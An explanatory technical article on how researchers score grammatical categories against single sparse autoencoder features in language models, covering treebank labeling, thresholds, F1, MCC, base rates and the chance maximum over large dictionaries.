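# Scoring linguistic categories by their single best-matching sparse autoencoder feature: precision, recall and F1

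## How a best-match score is computed

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained on those vectors. It converts each vector into a much longer list of mostly zeros, then reconstructs the vector from the few nonzero entries. Each position in the list is a feature (many papers write "latent"), and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. To test whether features correspond to grammatical categories, researchers often take a corpus in which linguists have labelled every word, treat each feature as a detector for one label, such as "determiner", and report the highest score any feature achieves, which is the category's best-match score.

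### What a feature is

Before SAEs, the single neuron was the natural candidate for a meaningful unit, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. This can work as long as only a few of the properties are present at once. If this hypothesis is right, a method that recovers the directions should yield units with one meaning each, and the SAE is an attempt at such a method.

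In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the SAE approximates an activation vector **x** as a fixed offset plus a sum of directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation, the amount of that direction in **x**. A part of the network known as the encoder computes the activations:

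$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

The encoder subtracts the offset, computes one weighted sum per feature, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU). Each feature's activation is therefore either positive or zero, and a feature is "off" when its activation is zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the activations, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. Later designs make activations sparse in other ways. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations on each token (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies).

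The designer chooses the size of the dictionary, usually as a multiple of the length of the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, used an SAE for Llama-3-8B with 131,072 features, 32 for each of the 4,096 numbers in the vector. On their corpus of 252,284 words, 130,246 of those features were active at least once, so a search for the best determiner feature has about one candidate for every two words of text.

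A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from few active features. The training objective has no term for meaning, so whether each feature stands for one thing has to be tested empirically. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat any description of a feature, such as "this one detects determiners", as a hypothesis about when the feature is active, and labelled text is one way to test it.

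### From a treebank to yes/no labels

A treebank is a corpus in which annotators have marked each word's part of speech and each sentence's syntactic structure. Many current treebanks follow Universal Dependencies, which uses the same categories across languages. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes the scheme's 17 part-of-speech tags and 37 types of syntactic relation. The May release of the Universal Dependencies collection contains 2.3 million sentences and 38 million words (Universal Dependencies, 2026).

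To score a feature, a researcher has to turn each annotation into a yes-or-no question about every token. This is easy for parts of speech. For the category "determiner", the answer is "yes" for a word tagged DET and "no" for every other word, so 17 tags become 17 questions.

A dependency relation holds between two words, so researchers must also decide which word to label. In "The old man sold his boat", the noun "man" depends on "sold" as its subject. Every word except the root of the sentence depends on exactly one other word, so researchers can label each dependent with the name of its relation. The label "subject" then applies to "man" but not to "The" or "old", though a school grammar would call all three words the subject. A feature that is on for the whole phrase would produce two false alarms for each hit.

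Constituents are spans of words, such as noun phrases, and treebanks like the Penn Treebank mark them directly. Token labels can mark every word in a span as positive, or only its first or last word. Noun phrases nest inside one another and together cover much of any text, so marking every word makes the category very common. Marking only an edge makes it rarer and tests whether the feature tracks a boundary. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) faced the same choice with spans of LaTeX code in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They counted every token inside a subscript as positive and left out the characters that open it. For texts in different languages, they averaged each neuron's activation over the whole sequence, and they note that this cannot distinguish a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs.

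Scoring also requires a rule for choosing negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues drew them from all tokens for parts of speech, but only from other verbs for verb tense. Excluding non-verbs can remove false alarms but doesn't affect hits or misses, so a feature's F1 for "past tense" can only rise or stay the same.

### Aligning subword tokens with words

The treebank labels words, but the model's tokenizer splits text into pieces that often do not match those words. Bondielli and colleagues assign a piece to a word if the piece's character range overlaps the word's. When a word has several pieces, researchers must then choose which activation represents the word.

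When a word is split into several tokens, Bondielli and colleagues use only the first. They argue that the word's identity first becomes available to the model there, and that averaging over the tokens might dilute the category's signal. This argument is sound for single-token words but doubtful for longer ones, because Llama-3-8B reads from left to right and has not yet seen the rest of the word at the first token. A word that begins with "un" may turn out to be an adjective, a noun or a verb. The model has read the whole word only at the last token, which Gurnee and colleagues used when they probed for two-word compounds such as "social security". A more lenient rule counts a feature as active for a word if it is active on any of the word's tokens, which gives long words more chances to match than short ones. Another option is to copy the word's label onto each token and count tokens instead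 of words, which gives long words more weight in the score.

The choice matters for names and rarer nouns and verbs, but hardly at all for determiners, which are mostly single pieces. Contractions add a small complication. Universal Dependencies splits French *au* into the preposition *à* and the determiner *le*, and an alignment by character position can assign the same activation to both.

### Counting, scoring and taking the maximum

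The researcher then binarizes each feature by choosing a threshold and calling the feature "on" wherever its activation exceeds it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026), which studies image models, counts any activation above zero as on. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold at a fraction of the feature's own maximum and tries ten fractions from 0 to 0.9. The choice of threshold can change a feature's score a good deal.

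Each token now falls into one of four cells. A true positive (TP) is a token of the category on which the feature is on; a false positive (FP) is a token outside the category on which it is on; a false negative (FN) is a token of the category on which it is off. All other tokens are true negatives. From these counts come the standard measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

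$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the feature's "on" tokens that belong to the category. Recall is the share of the category's tokens for which the feature is on. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are determiners, and a feature is on for 700 tokens, of which 650 are determiners. Then there are 650 true positives, 50 false positives and 350 false negatives. Precision is 650/700 = 0.93, recall is 650/1,000 = 0.65, and F1 is 1,300/1,700 = 0.76. None of these scores uses the 8,950 true negatives. Accuracy does, and it would be 96% here, but a feature that is never on would still get 90%, which is why researchers avoid accuracy for categories that cover a small part of the text.

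The researcher repeats the calculation for every feature in the dictionary. Imagine two more features in the same corpus, one that is on only for the word "the" and one that is on for short function words in general:

| Feature (invented figures) | Tokens on | Determiners among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On for most determiners | 700 | 650 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| On only for "the" | 500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
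| On for short function words | 3,000 | 960 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

By F1 the feature for most determiners wins, though precision or recall alone would each have picked a different winner. For a category $c$ with labels $y_c$, and with $z_i$ for the on/off values of feature $i$, the selection is

$$i^*(c) = \arg\max_{i}\; F_1(y_c, z_i)$$

where "arg max" means the feature at which the score is highest. The best-match score is the F1 of that feature, $\max_i F_1(y_c, z_i)$. To get one number for a whole dictionary, researchers average over the set $C$ of categories:

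$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \max_{i}\; F_1(y_c, z_i)$$

Karvonen and colleagues call this average "coverage". They computed it for SAEs trained on chess and Othello models, where the categories are facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and a program can label every position without error. In chess, twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 categories. A coverage of 1 would mean that every category has a feature that detects it perfectly. (Bondielli and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of a category's tokens on which at least one of a chosen group of features is active, a kind of recall that does not account for false positives.) The average gives every category equal weight, whether it has five tokens or five thousand. Taking a maximum over many candidates also raises the score by itself, and Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries inflate it.

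### Best feature for a category, best category for a feature

The practice of matching single units to human labels is older than SAEs, but early work found the best label for each unit rather than the best unit for each label. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) studied networks that classify images, using pictures in which annotators had labelled individual pixels with concepts such as "cat" or "black". It set each unit's threshold so that the unit was on for the top 0.5% of image positions, then measured the overlap between the "on" region and each concept by intersection over union (IoU), TP/(TP+FP+FN). Each unit received the label with the highest IoU. For the determiner feature above, IoU would be 650/1,050, or 0.62. IoU is lower than F1 except at 0 and 1, but F1 equals 2·IoU/(1+IoU), so the two measures rank candidates in the same order at a given threshold. *Network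 Dissection* counted a unit as a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04, which corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08.

They also tested whether an arbitrary set of axes would match human labels as well as the original units do. They randomly rotated the 256 units of one layer, which mixes the units together but preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the original units matched human labels better, at least in that image network.

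Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, wrote the procedure as an arg max over concepts for each neuron and extended it to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their concepts for that model included parts of speech, but as properties of a sentence pair ("the premise contains a plural noun") rather than of a word. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) instead started from a linguistic concept and used IoU to rank all neurons for it. In the same year, Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers limited to one or a few neurons to find the best neurons for over 100 categories, including parts of speech and dependency relations. The present best-match score uses SAE features in place of neurons.

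Work on SAEs uses both directions of search, and they can give different results for the same feature. Searching over features tests whether the dictionary contains a good detector of determiners. It returns the highest-scoring feature for each category, even if the score is low, and discards the rest, including the feature for "the" in the table. Searching over categories instead finds the category that each feature matches best, so the feature for "the" counts as a determiner feature with an F1 of 0.67. The function-word feature may get a different label. If it is on for 1,100 of the corpus's 1,200 prepositions, its F1 is 0.52 for prepositions and 0.48 for determiners, so it is labeled "preposition".

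Averages over the two searches differ just as much. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) scores each feature by the concept on which its F1 is highest, then averages over features to measure how specialised they are. In a dictionary for ordinary text, this average could be low because most features concern topics or particular phrases, even if one feature detects determiners very well. The searches also differ greatly in size. With 17 tags and 131,072 features, a feature's best score is the maximum of 17 numbers, while a category's best score is the maximum of 131,072.

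A related score measures how well the category predicts whether the feature is on. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses this score with parts of speech as the categories, for features that are active on a large share of tokens. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two yes/no variables, this area is the average of precision (the share of "on" tokens that belong to the category) and the share of "off" tokens that lie outside the category. The determiner feature in the example would score 0.95, although it misses 350 of the 1,000 determiners.

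## Thresholds and the choice between precision, recall and F1

In the invented corpus of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 determiners, the winning feature was on for 700 tokens, of which 650 were determiners. Suppose the dictionary also contains a broader feature and a much narrower one:

| Feature (invented figures) | Tokens on | Determiners among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
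| Original | 700 | 650 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Broad | 1,500 | 900 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Narrow | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The narrow feature has the highest precision, the broad one the highest recall and the original one the highest F1, so any of the three could be called "the best determiner feature".

Precision and recall work badly as the only criterion, because a useless feature can reach 1 on either. A feature that is on for a single token has perfect precision if that token happens to be a determiner, and a feature that is always on has perfect recall. F1 is low whenever either of them is low. But it also gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed determiner, and nothing about grammar requires that. The F-beta score makes the weight a choice:

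$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP+\beta^2 FN+FP}$$

Setting β = 1 gives F1. A larger β penalizes misses more heavily relative to false alarms. At β = 2, the broad feature scores 0.82 and the original scores 0.69. At β = 0.5, the original scores 0.86 and the broad feature scores 0.64. Their scores are equal at β ≈ 1.17, so the original leads under F1, but a researcher could reasonably have chosen a slightly larger β that put the broad feature ahead. The narrow feature scores highest only when β is below about 0.1.

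### Base rates

A category's base rate, *p*, is the share of tokens that belong to it. A feature that is on for every token has precision *p* and recall 1, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A feature that is on for a random share *s* of the tokens carries no information about a category. If the category covers a share *p* of the tokens, the feature's F1 is about 2*ps*/(*p*+*s*), which grows with *s* and is highest when the feature is always on. For a category that covers 17% of the tokens, an always-on feature has an F1 of 0.29. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove more generally that if a score is unrelated to the label, marking every example as positive maximises expected F1.

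The base rate also affects good features. Take one that is on for 90% of a category's tokens and for 2% of all other tokens. With recall *r* and false-positive rate *q*, its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2rp}{p + rp + q(1-p)}$$

| Base rate | F1 if always on | Precision (90% recall, 2% false positives) | F1 of the same feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
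| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The feature separates the category from other tokens equally well in every row. Its F1 falls because a rare category has many more tokens outside it, and false alarms on 2% of those tokens soon outnumber the hits. An F1 of 0.87 for determiners and 0.46 for a rare dependency relation could therefore come from equally good detectors. Reporting the always-on score beside each F1 gives a baseline for that category but does not correct for the extra false alarms.

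Averages of F1 over categories have the same problem. Lipton and colleagues give an example with two labels, at base rates of 0.5 and 0.1. Always-on predictions score 0.67 and 0.18, an average of 0.42. Perfect predictions for the rare label raise the average to more than 0.8, while perfect predictions for the common one raise it only to 0.59. The coverage score that Karvonen and colleagues used is an average of this kind, so a good detector raises a dictionary's score most when the category is rare, because the always-on score is then close to zero.

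The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is an alternative that uses all four cells of the table:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{n_{\text{on}}\; n_{\text{off}}\; n_{\text{in}}\; n_{\text{out}}}}$$

The four counts under the root are the tokens on which the feature is on, those on which it is off, those in the category and those outside it. For two yes/no variables, MCC equals the Pearson correlation. It runs from −1 to 1, and a feature unrelated to the category scores about 0 at any base rate. For a feature that is always on, the formula gives 0/0, which software usually reports as 0. The original, broad and narrow features score 0.76, 0.70 and 0.30. The order is the same under F1, but the narrow feature is further behind. MCC stays the same if we swap both "determiner" with "not a determiner" and "on" with "off", whereas F1 can change a great deal.

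MCC gives all categories the same zero point, but it still depends on the base rate, so scores are not fully comparable across categories. The feature with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate has an MCC of 0.85 at a base rate of 10% and 0.52 at 1%. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random token of the category has a higher activation than a random token outside it, with ties counting half. For this feature it is 0.94 at every base rate, even 0.1%, where 96% of the tokens that activate the feature are false positives.

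### Rules for setting the threshold

The three features in the first table could also be one feature at three thresholds. Suppose a feature's activations run up to 10 and the researcher counts it as on only above a chosen value:

| Threshold | Tokens on | Determiners among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 900 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
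| 3 | 700 | 650 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Raising the threshold can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. Precision usually rises, but it need not.

The simplest rule counts every activation above zero. It needs no tuning and treats all features alike, but it gives a barely measurable activation the same weight as the strongest one. Here it lowers the feature's F1 by 0.08.

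A second rule sets the threshold at a fraction of the feature's own maximum. One-tenth of the maximum is 1 in this example, the best threshold in the table. The weakness of this rule is that the maximum comes from a single token. If one unusual token had an activation of 40, a grid of tenths would offer 0, 4, 8 and so on, and would miss the threshold of 1. A larger corpus is also more likely to contain such a token, so the same fraction can mean a different threshold on different data. (*InterPLM*, a study of protein models, tries five fixed values on normalised activations.)

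A quantile rule instead fixes the share of tokens on which the feature is on. The 0.5% used in *Network Dissection* would leave the feature on for 50 tokens here, and even if all 50 were determiners, recall would be 5% and F1 under 0.10. A fixed quantile limits recall and F1 for any category much more common than the quantile. When the quantile equals the category's base rate, there are as many false positives as false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are equal, as they are at a threshold of 1.

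Several quantiles also give the same threshold when most activations are zero. The example feature is off for 85% of tokens, so the 10th to 80th percentiles are all zero, and the nine deciles give only two distinct thresholds, zero and the 90th percentile. Computing quantiles over only the active tokens avoids this, but the same quantile then marks a different share of the corpus for each feature.

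In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compare SAE features with other ways of finding concepts such as animals, countries and days of the week in a model's activations. Their sentences end just before a word for the concept, as in a description of Egypt that stops before "Egypt", and they take the activation at the last token. They binarize every feature at nine quantile thresholds, compute the Matthews correlation coefficient at each against labels for related and unrelated examples, and keep the feature's best value. They then use directions from the 16 highest-scoring features to steer the model's output. Using the best of nine thresholds avoids penalizing a feature for a badly placed threshold, but each extra threshold also gives unrelated features another chance to score well.

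### What the SAE has already cut off

"Above zero" means different things in different SAEs. The basic ReLU design cuts the encoder's values at zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature during training. If the encoder's value *z* for feature *i* is above that threshold, the activation is *z*, and otherwise it is zero:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

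The researcher can raise this threshold afterwards but cannot lower it using the activations alone. If training had set θ to 3 for the feature in the table, 250 of the determiners would have an activation of zero, the same as any unrelated token. The best possible F1 would then be 0.76 instead of 0.80, and searching over thresholds would not reveal the loss. Scoring the encoder's values before the threshold is applied could recover those determiners, but the score would then describe the encoder's direction rather than the feature as the SAE uses it.

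A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest values on each token, so whether a feature is on also depends on the other features. A feature can have the same encoder value on two determiners but be on for only one, because a rare topic in the other's sentence activates several stronger features. No single threshold on the feature's own value reproduces this. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, also point out that computing one feature of a TopK SAE requires loading the whole encoder, while one feature of a JumpReLU SAE needs only its own weights and bias.

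Differences in "above zero" scores between two kinds of SAE therefore partly reflect their built-in thresholds. A dictionary with strict thresholds will tend to have higher precision and lower recall, even if its directions are no better aligned with grammar.

### The threshold that maximises F1

The remaining rule is to choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. Where that threshold lies follows from a short calculation. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of tokens on which the feature is on plus the number of tokens in the category:

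$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{\text{tokens on} + \text{tokens in the category}}$$

Suppose the researcher lowers the threshold and the feature becomes active on *m* more tokens, a fraction *q* of which are in the category. The numerator of F1 grows by 2*qm* and the denominator by *m*, so F1 rises if 2*q* is larger than the current F1, that is, if *q* is more than half the current F1.

In the example, lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 adds 300 tokens, of which 150 are determiners. That proportion, 0.50, is more than half the current F1 (0.76 / 2 = 0.38), so F1 rises to 0.80. Lowering the threshold further to 0 adds 500 tokens, of which 100 are determiners. That proportion, 0.20, is less than half the new F1 (0.80 / 2 = 0.40), so F1 falls to 0.72.

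Lipton and colleagues prove the corresponding result for classifiers whose scores are calibrated probabilities, meaning that among examples with a score of 0.3, 30% are positive. The threshold that maximizes F1 is then exactly half the maximum F1. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5. For F-beta, the same calculation gives a threshold equal to the maximum F-beta divided by 1 + β².

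If a weak feature can reach an F1 of at most 0.30, the F1-maximising rule therefore accepts groups of tokens of which as few as 15% belong to the category. Lipton and colleagues found an extreme case when assigning 26,853 subject headings to biomedical articles. With thresholds that maximised the average F1 over headings, their system assigned several very rare headings, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents, even though the best F1 for "Platypus" was below 0.0005. When no feature matches a category well, an F1-maximising search will likewise tend to favour low thresholds and features that are active on much of the text. The researcher should then check how often the best-scoring feature is active before describing it as a detector.

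Raw SAE activations are not calibrated probabilities, since training uses no grammatical labels. Their scale also differs between features. For example, nearly all tokens with an activation of 3 may be determiners for one feature, but hardly any for another. A researcher therefore cannot set the threshold at half of F1 and has to find it by trying values on labelled text.

However, a good threshold can exist without calibration. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks examples in the same order as their true probabilities has a threshold with the highest possible F-beta. A feature meets this condition if tokens with higher activations are more likely to belong to the category. A feature might fail to meet it for determiners if it activates weakly on them and strongly on "that" as a pronoun, because every threshold low enough to include the determiners also includes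 the pronoun.

Tuning the threshold can matter a lot when the positive class is rare. In *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015), the best possible F1 on 100,000 artificial examples was 67.5%. Without tuned thresholds, the best classifier reached 58.0%. Tuning brought two classifiers to the optimum, but logistic regression reached at most 56.5%, so a better threshold is not always enough. The data were designed to show this effect, so the gain may be different for SAE features.

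Choosing the threshold on data also introduces error, especially for rare categories. Lipton and colleagues analysed a score unrelated to the label, for which the best choice is to mark every example positive. In a small sample, marking only the highest-scoring example can look better if that example happens to be positive. The risk remains until the sample has roughly (1−*p*)/*p*² examples, where *p* is the proportion of positives. That is 9,900 for a category with 1% of tokens, but about a million for one with 0.1%, four times the size of the corpus that Bondielli and colleagues used. The F1 values involved are tiny, so this error alone cannot produce an impressive match, but the threshold chosen for a rare category may carry little information about the feature.

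### How precision changes with activation in practice

A feature's weak activations can match a category much less reliably than its strong ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer language model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% among tokens where the feature was barely active and 98% among those where its activation was above 5.

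Even the 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate, so the weak activations carry information. Whether to count them depends on the metric. By the half-of-F1 rule, counting them lowers F1 if the feature's F1 is above 0.50 and raises it if it is below. A researcher who cared only about precision would set the threshold at 5 or higher and miss the Arabic text on which the feature activates more weakly.

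The feature was also off for some Arabic text. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", and a second feature was on in exactly those places. When the tokenizer split a character into several tokens, the feature typically responded only to the last. No threshold can recover tokens with an activation of zero. To measure precision and recall together, Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and a yes/no test for Arabic script, over 40 million tokens. This correlation resembles the Matthews coefficient, but it uses the activation's full range of values, so it needs no threshold and gives strong activations more weight.

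They put more weight on precision than on recall because they wanted to know whether a feature has a single meaning, and a feature with several unrelated meanings would produce false alarms. They also argue that strong activations deserve more attention, because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation. Both arguments favour a high threshold when the question is what one feature responds to. They are weaker when the question is whether a dictionary has a feature for determiners in general, since a feature that misses most determiners is then a poor answer even if its precision is high.

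Some apparent errors at low activations may also be mistakes in the labels. The automatic test for DNA sequences, for example, missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation, which made the DNA feature appear less precise than it was. Hand annotation makes such mistakes less likely, but the category boundaries in a treebank's guidelines can still differ from the model's.

Wu and colleagues chose the F1-maximising threshold for a benchmark of SAEs and other detection methods. They took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models and had a language model write passages containing each concept. Each method scores how strongly the concept is present in a passage. They report F1 on a test set in which half of the passages contain the concept, and again after adding 3,600 negative passages, which lowers the positive share to about 1%.

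The methods ranked in almost the same order on both versions, so the ranking seems fairly robust to the base rate. SAEs performed poorly despite their sparsity, and two other methods that look for a single direction, one of them based on principal components, also got much worse. The F1 values, however, are not comparable between versions. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 on the balanced version and about 0.02 on the other. The same detector, with 90% recall and 2% false positives, would score 0.94 on the first and 0.46 on the second. Since most grammatical and semantic categories each cover far less than half of tokens, an F1 from a balanced sample overstates how well a feature would do on ordinary text.

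Wu and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which requires no threshold. The SAE features averaged 0.695 when they were chosen by their published descriptions. When the researchers instead chose the feature with the highest area on separate training passages, the average rose to 0.917. The best method, which uses the difference between the mean activations of positive and negative examples, averaged 0.942. Much of the SAEs' apparent weakness in detection therefore came from the choice of feature, and a best-match search makes that choice using the labels.

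### Recall per token and recall per span

Recall for constituents can be measured per token or per span, because a noun phrase can contain several tokens. In "The old man with the wooden leg sold his boat", the subject is a noun phrase of seven words. Suppose each word is one token and a feature is on only for "man". Per-token recall is the share of the phrase's tokens on which the feature is on, which is 1/7, or 0.14. Per-span recall is the share of phrases with at least one token on which the feature is on, which is 1/1, or 1, for this single phrase.

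Nesting makes per-span recall even more lenient. The subject contains two smaller noun phrases, "the old man" and "the wooden leg". If the researcher counts all three, the single activation on "man" hits both the whole subject and "the old man".

Per-span recall makes sense because a feature that fires only once in a phrase, at its head or first word, may still be a good phrase detector. Per-token recall would lower its score for not firing on the other tokens. *InterPLM* applies the idea to proteins, treating amino acids as tokens and annotated regions, called domains, as spans. It calculates precision per amino acid and recall per domain, then combines the two in an F1 score.

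That combination makes a high score easier to reach by chance. One hit earns credit for the entire span, and the tokens that the feature misses inside the span cost nothing. If a feature is on for a random share *s* of tokens, its expected per-token recall is *s*, but the chance that it hits a span of *L* tokens is

$$1-(1-s)^L$$

A feature that fires on a random 10% of tokens has a 52% chance of firing at least once in the seven-word phrase and an 88% chance in a 20-word clause. Precision stays at the base rate in both cases.

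Suppose the corpus of 10,000 tokens has 1,000 non-nested noun phrases of four tokens each, so 40% of tokens are in a noun phrase. The table compares three features under the two rules. The second feature is on for the 500 instances of "the", each in a different noun phrase.

| Feature (invented figures) | Precision | Recall per token | F1 with it | Recall per span | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
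| On at random for 10% of tokens | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| On only for "the" | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Always on | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The random feature's F1 more than doubles. The always-on score stays the same, but the scores of features that are on only occasionally, as most SAE features are, come much closer to it. The score of the feature for "the" rises from well below the always-on score to above it, so a best-match search could now return that feature as a noun-phrase feature.

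Because the mixed score's precision and recall count different units, they can't both be calculated from a single table of true and false positives, and the half-of-F1 rule no longer gives the best threshold. Counting spans for both would make the units match. A researcher could treat each unbroken run of "on" tokens as a proposed phrase and accept it only if its first and last words match those of a phrase in the treebank. The feature for "the" would then fail on every four-word phrase, but so would a feature that marks only the head noun.

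A less strict remedy is to keep the mixed score and compare it with the score of a feature that is on for the same number of randomly chosen tokens. For 500 random tokens the expected score is about 0.25, so the 0.67 for "the" is far above chance. This comparison identifies features that score well only because one hit per phrase is enough, but it does not distinguish a feature for noun phrases from a feature for a word that usually occurs in them.

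## What chance alone produces when the best of many features is taken

Comparing a feature's score with that of a feature that activates on random tokens is fair if the researcher picked the feature in advance. But a best-match feature is the highest scorer among tens of thousands, and some feature would score highest even if none of them had anything to do with determiners. The chance maximum is the best-match score to expect when no feature in the dictionary is related to the category.

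### One random feature

Suppose a corpus has *N* tokens, of which *P* belong to the category, and a feature is on for *K* tokens scattered at random. Let *X* be the number of those *K* tokens that belong to the category. This is the same problem as drawing *K* balls without replacement from an urn of *N* balls, *P* of them red, so *X* follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$\Pr(X=x)=\frac{\binom{P}{x}\binom{N-P}{K-x}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

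The numerator counts the ways to choose *x* tokens from the category and the other *K* − *x* from outside it. The denominator counts all the ways to choose *K* tokens. *X* is also the number of true positives, so

$$F_1=\frac{2X}{P+K}$$

The average overlap is *KP*/*N*. When *K* equals *P*, F1 is simply *X*/*P*, and its average is the category's base rate.

### The best of *m* random features

Let *q* be the probability that one random feature reaches some F1 value. Among *m* independent features, *mq* reach it on average, and the probability that at least one does is

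$$1-(1-q)^m \approx 1-e^{-mq}$$

If *q* is 1/*m*, this probability is 63%. The best feature's score is therefore typically one that a single random feature would reach about once in *m* tries. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, that is as unlikely as getting 17 heads in a row with a fair coin. Such a score would be remarkable for a feature chosen in advance, but a search through the whole dictionary will usually find a feature that scores this high.

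How high that score is depends on the shape of the noise. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln *m*). *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof. Let $Z_i$ be the deviation of feature *i* from the average. For any positive δ,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i Z_i\Big]\le\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\delta Z_i}\big]\le\frac{\ln m}{\delta}+\frac{\sigma^2\delta}{2}$$

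The first step holds because the exponential of the largest deviation is one of the terms in the sum, so it can't exceed the sum. Moving the average inside the logarithm uses Jensen's inequality. The second step uses the average of $e^{\delta Z}$ when *Z* is normally distributed. The right-hand side is smallest at δ = √(2 ln *m*)/σ, which gives the bound.

The bound holds even if the features are not independent. *On the Role of Channel Capacity in Learning Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) notes that it is also close to the true expected maximum when the features are uncorrelated and *m* is very large. With 130,246 features, the bound is 4.85 standard deviations, and the expected maximum for independent features is about 4.45. That maximum grows slowly, from about 3.85 for 10,000 features to 4.86 for a million.

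### Three worked cases

The table gives the best score that chance alone produces among 130,246 random features, the number of features active in the treebank of Bondielli and colleagues. Each random feature is active on as many tokens as the category contains.

| Tokens in corpus (*N*) | Tokens in category (*P* = *K*) | Average F1 | Typical best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.40 or 0.60 |
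| 10,000 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.10 or 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

In the 500-token sample, an F1 of 0.6 requires an overlap of three of the five tokens. The probability for one feature is

$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}\binom{495}{2}}{\binom{500}{5}}=\frac{10\times 122{,}265}{255{,}244{,}687{,}600}\approx 4.8\times10^{-6}$$

Multiplying this probability by the 130,246 features gives an expected 0.6 features with an F1 of at least 0.6, so the chance that at least one feature reaches that score is about 46%. About 100 features would overlap with the category on at least two tokens by chance, so a best score of 0.4 or more is practically certain. A researcher who labelled 500 tokens by hand and found a feature with an F1 of 0.6 for a category with five examples would therefore have learned almost nothing.

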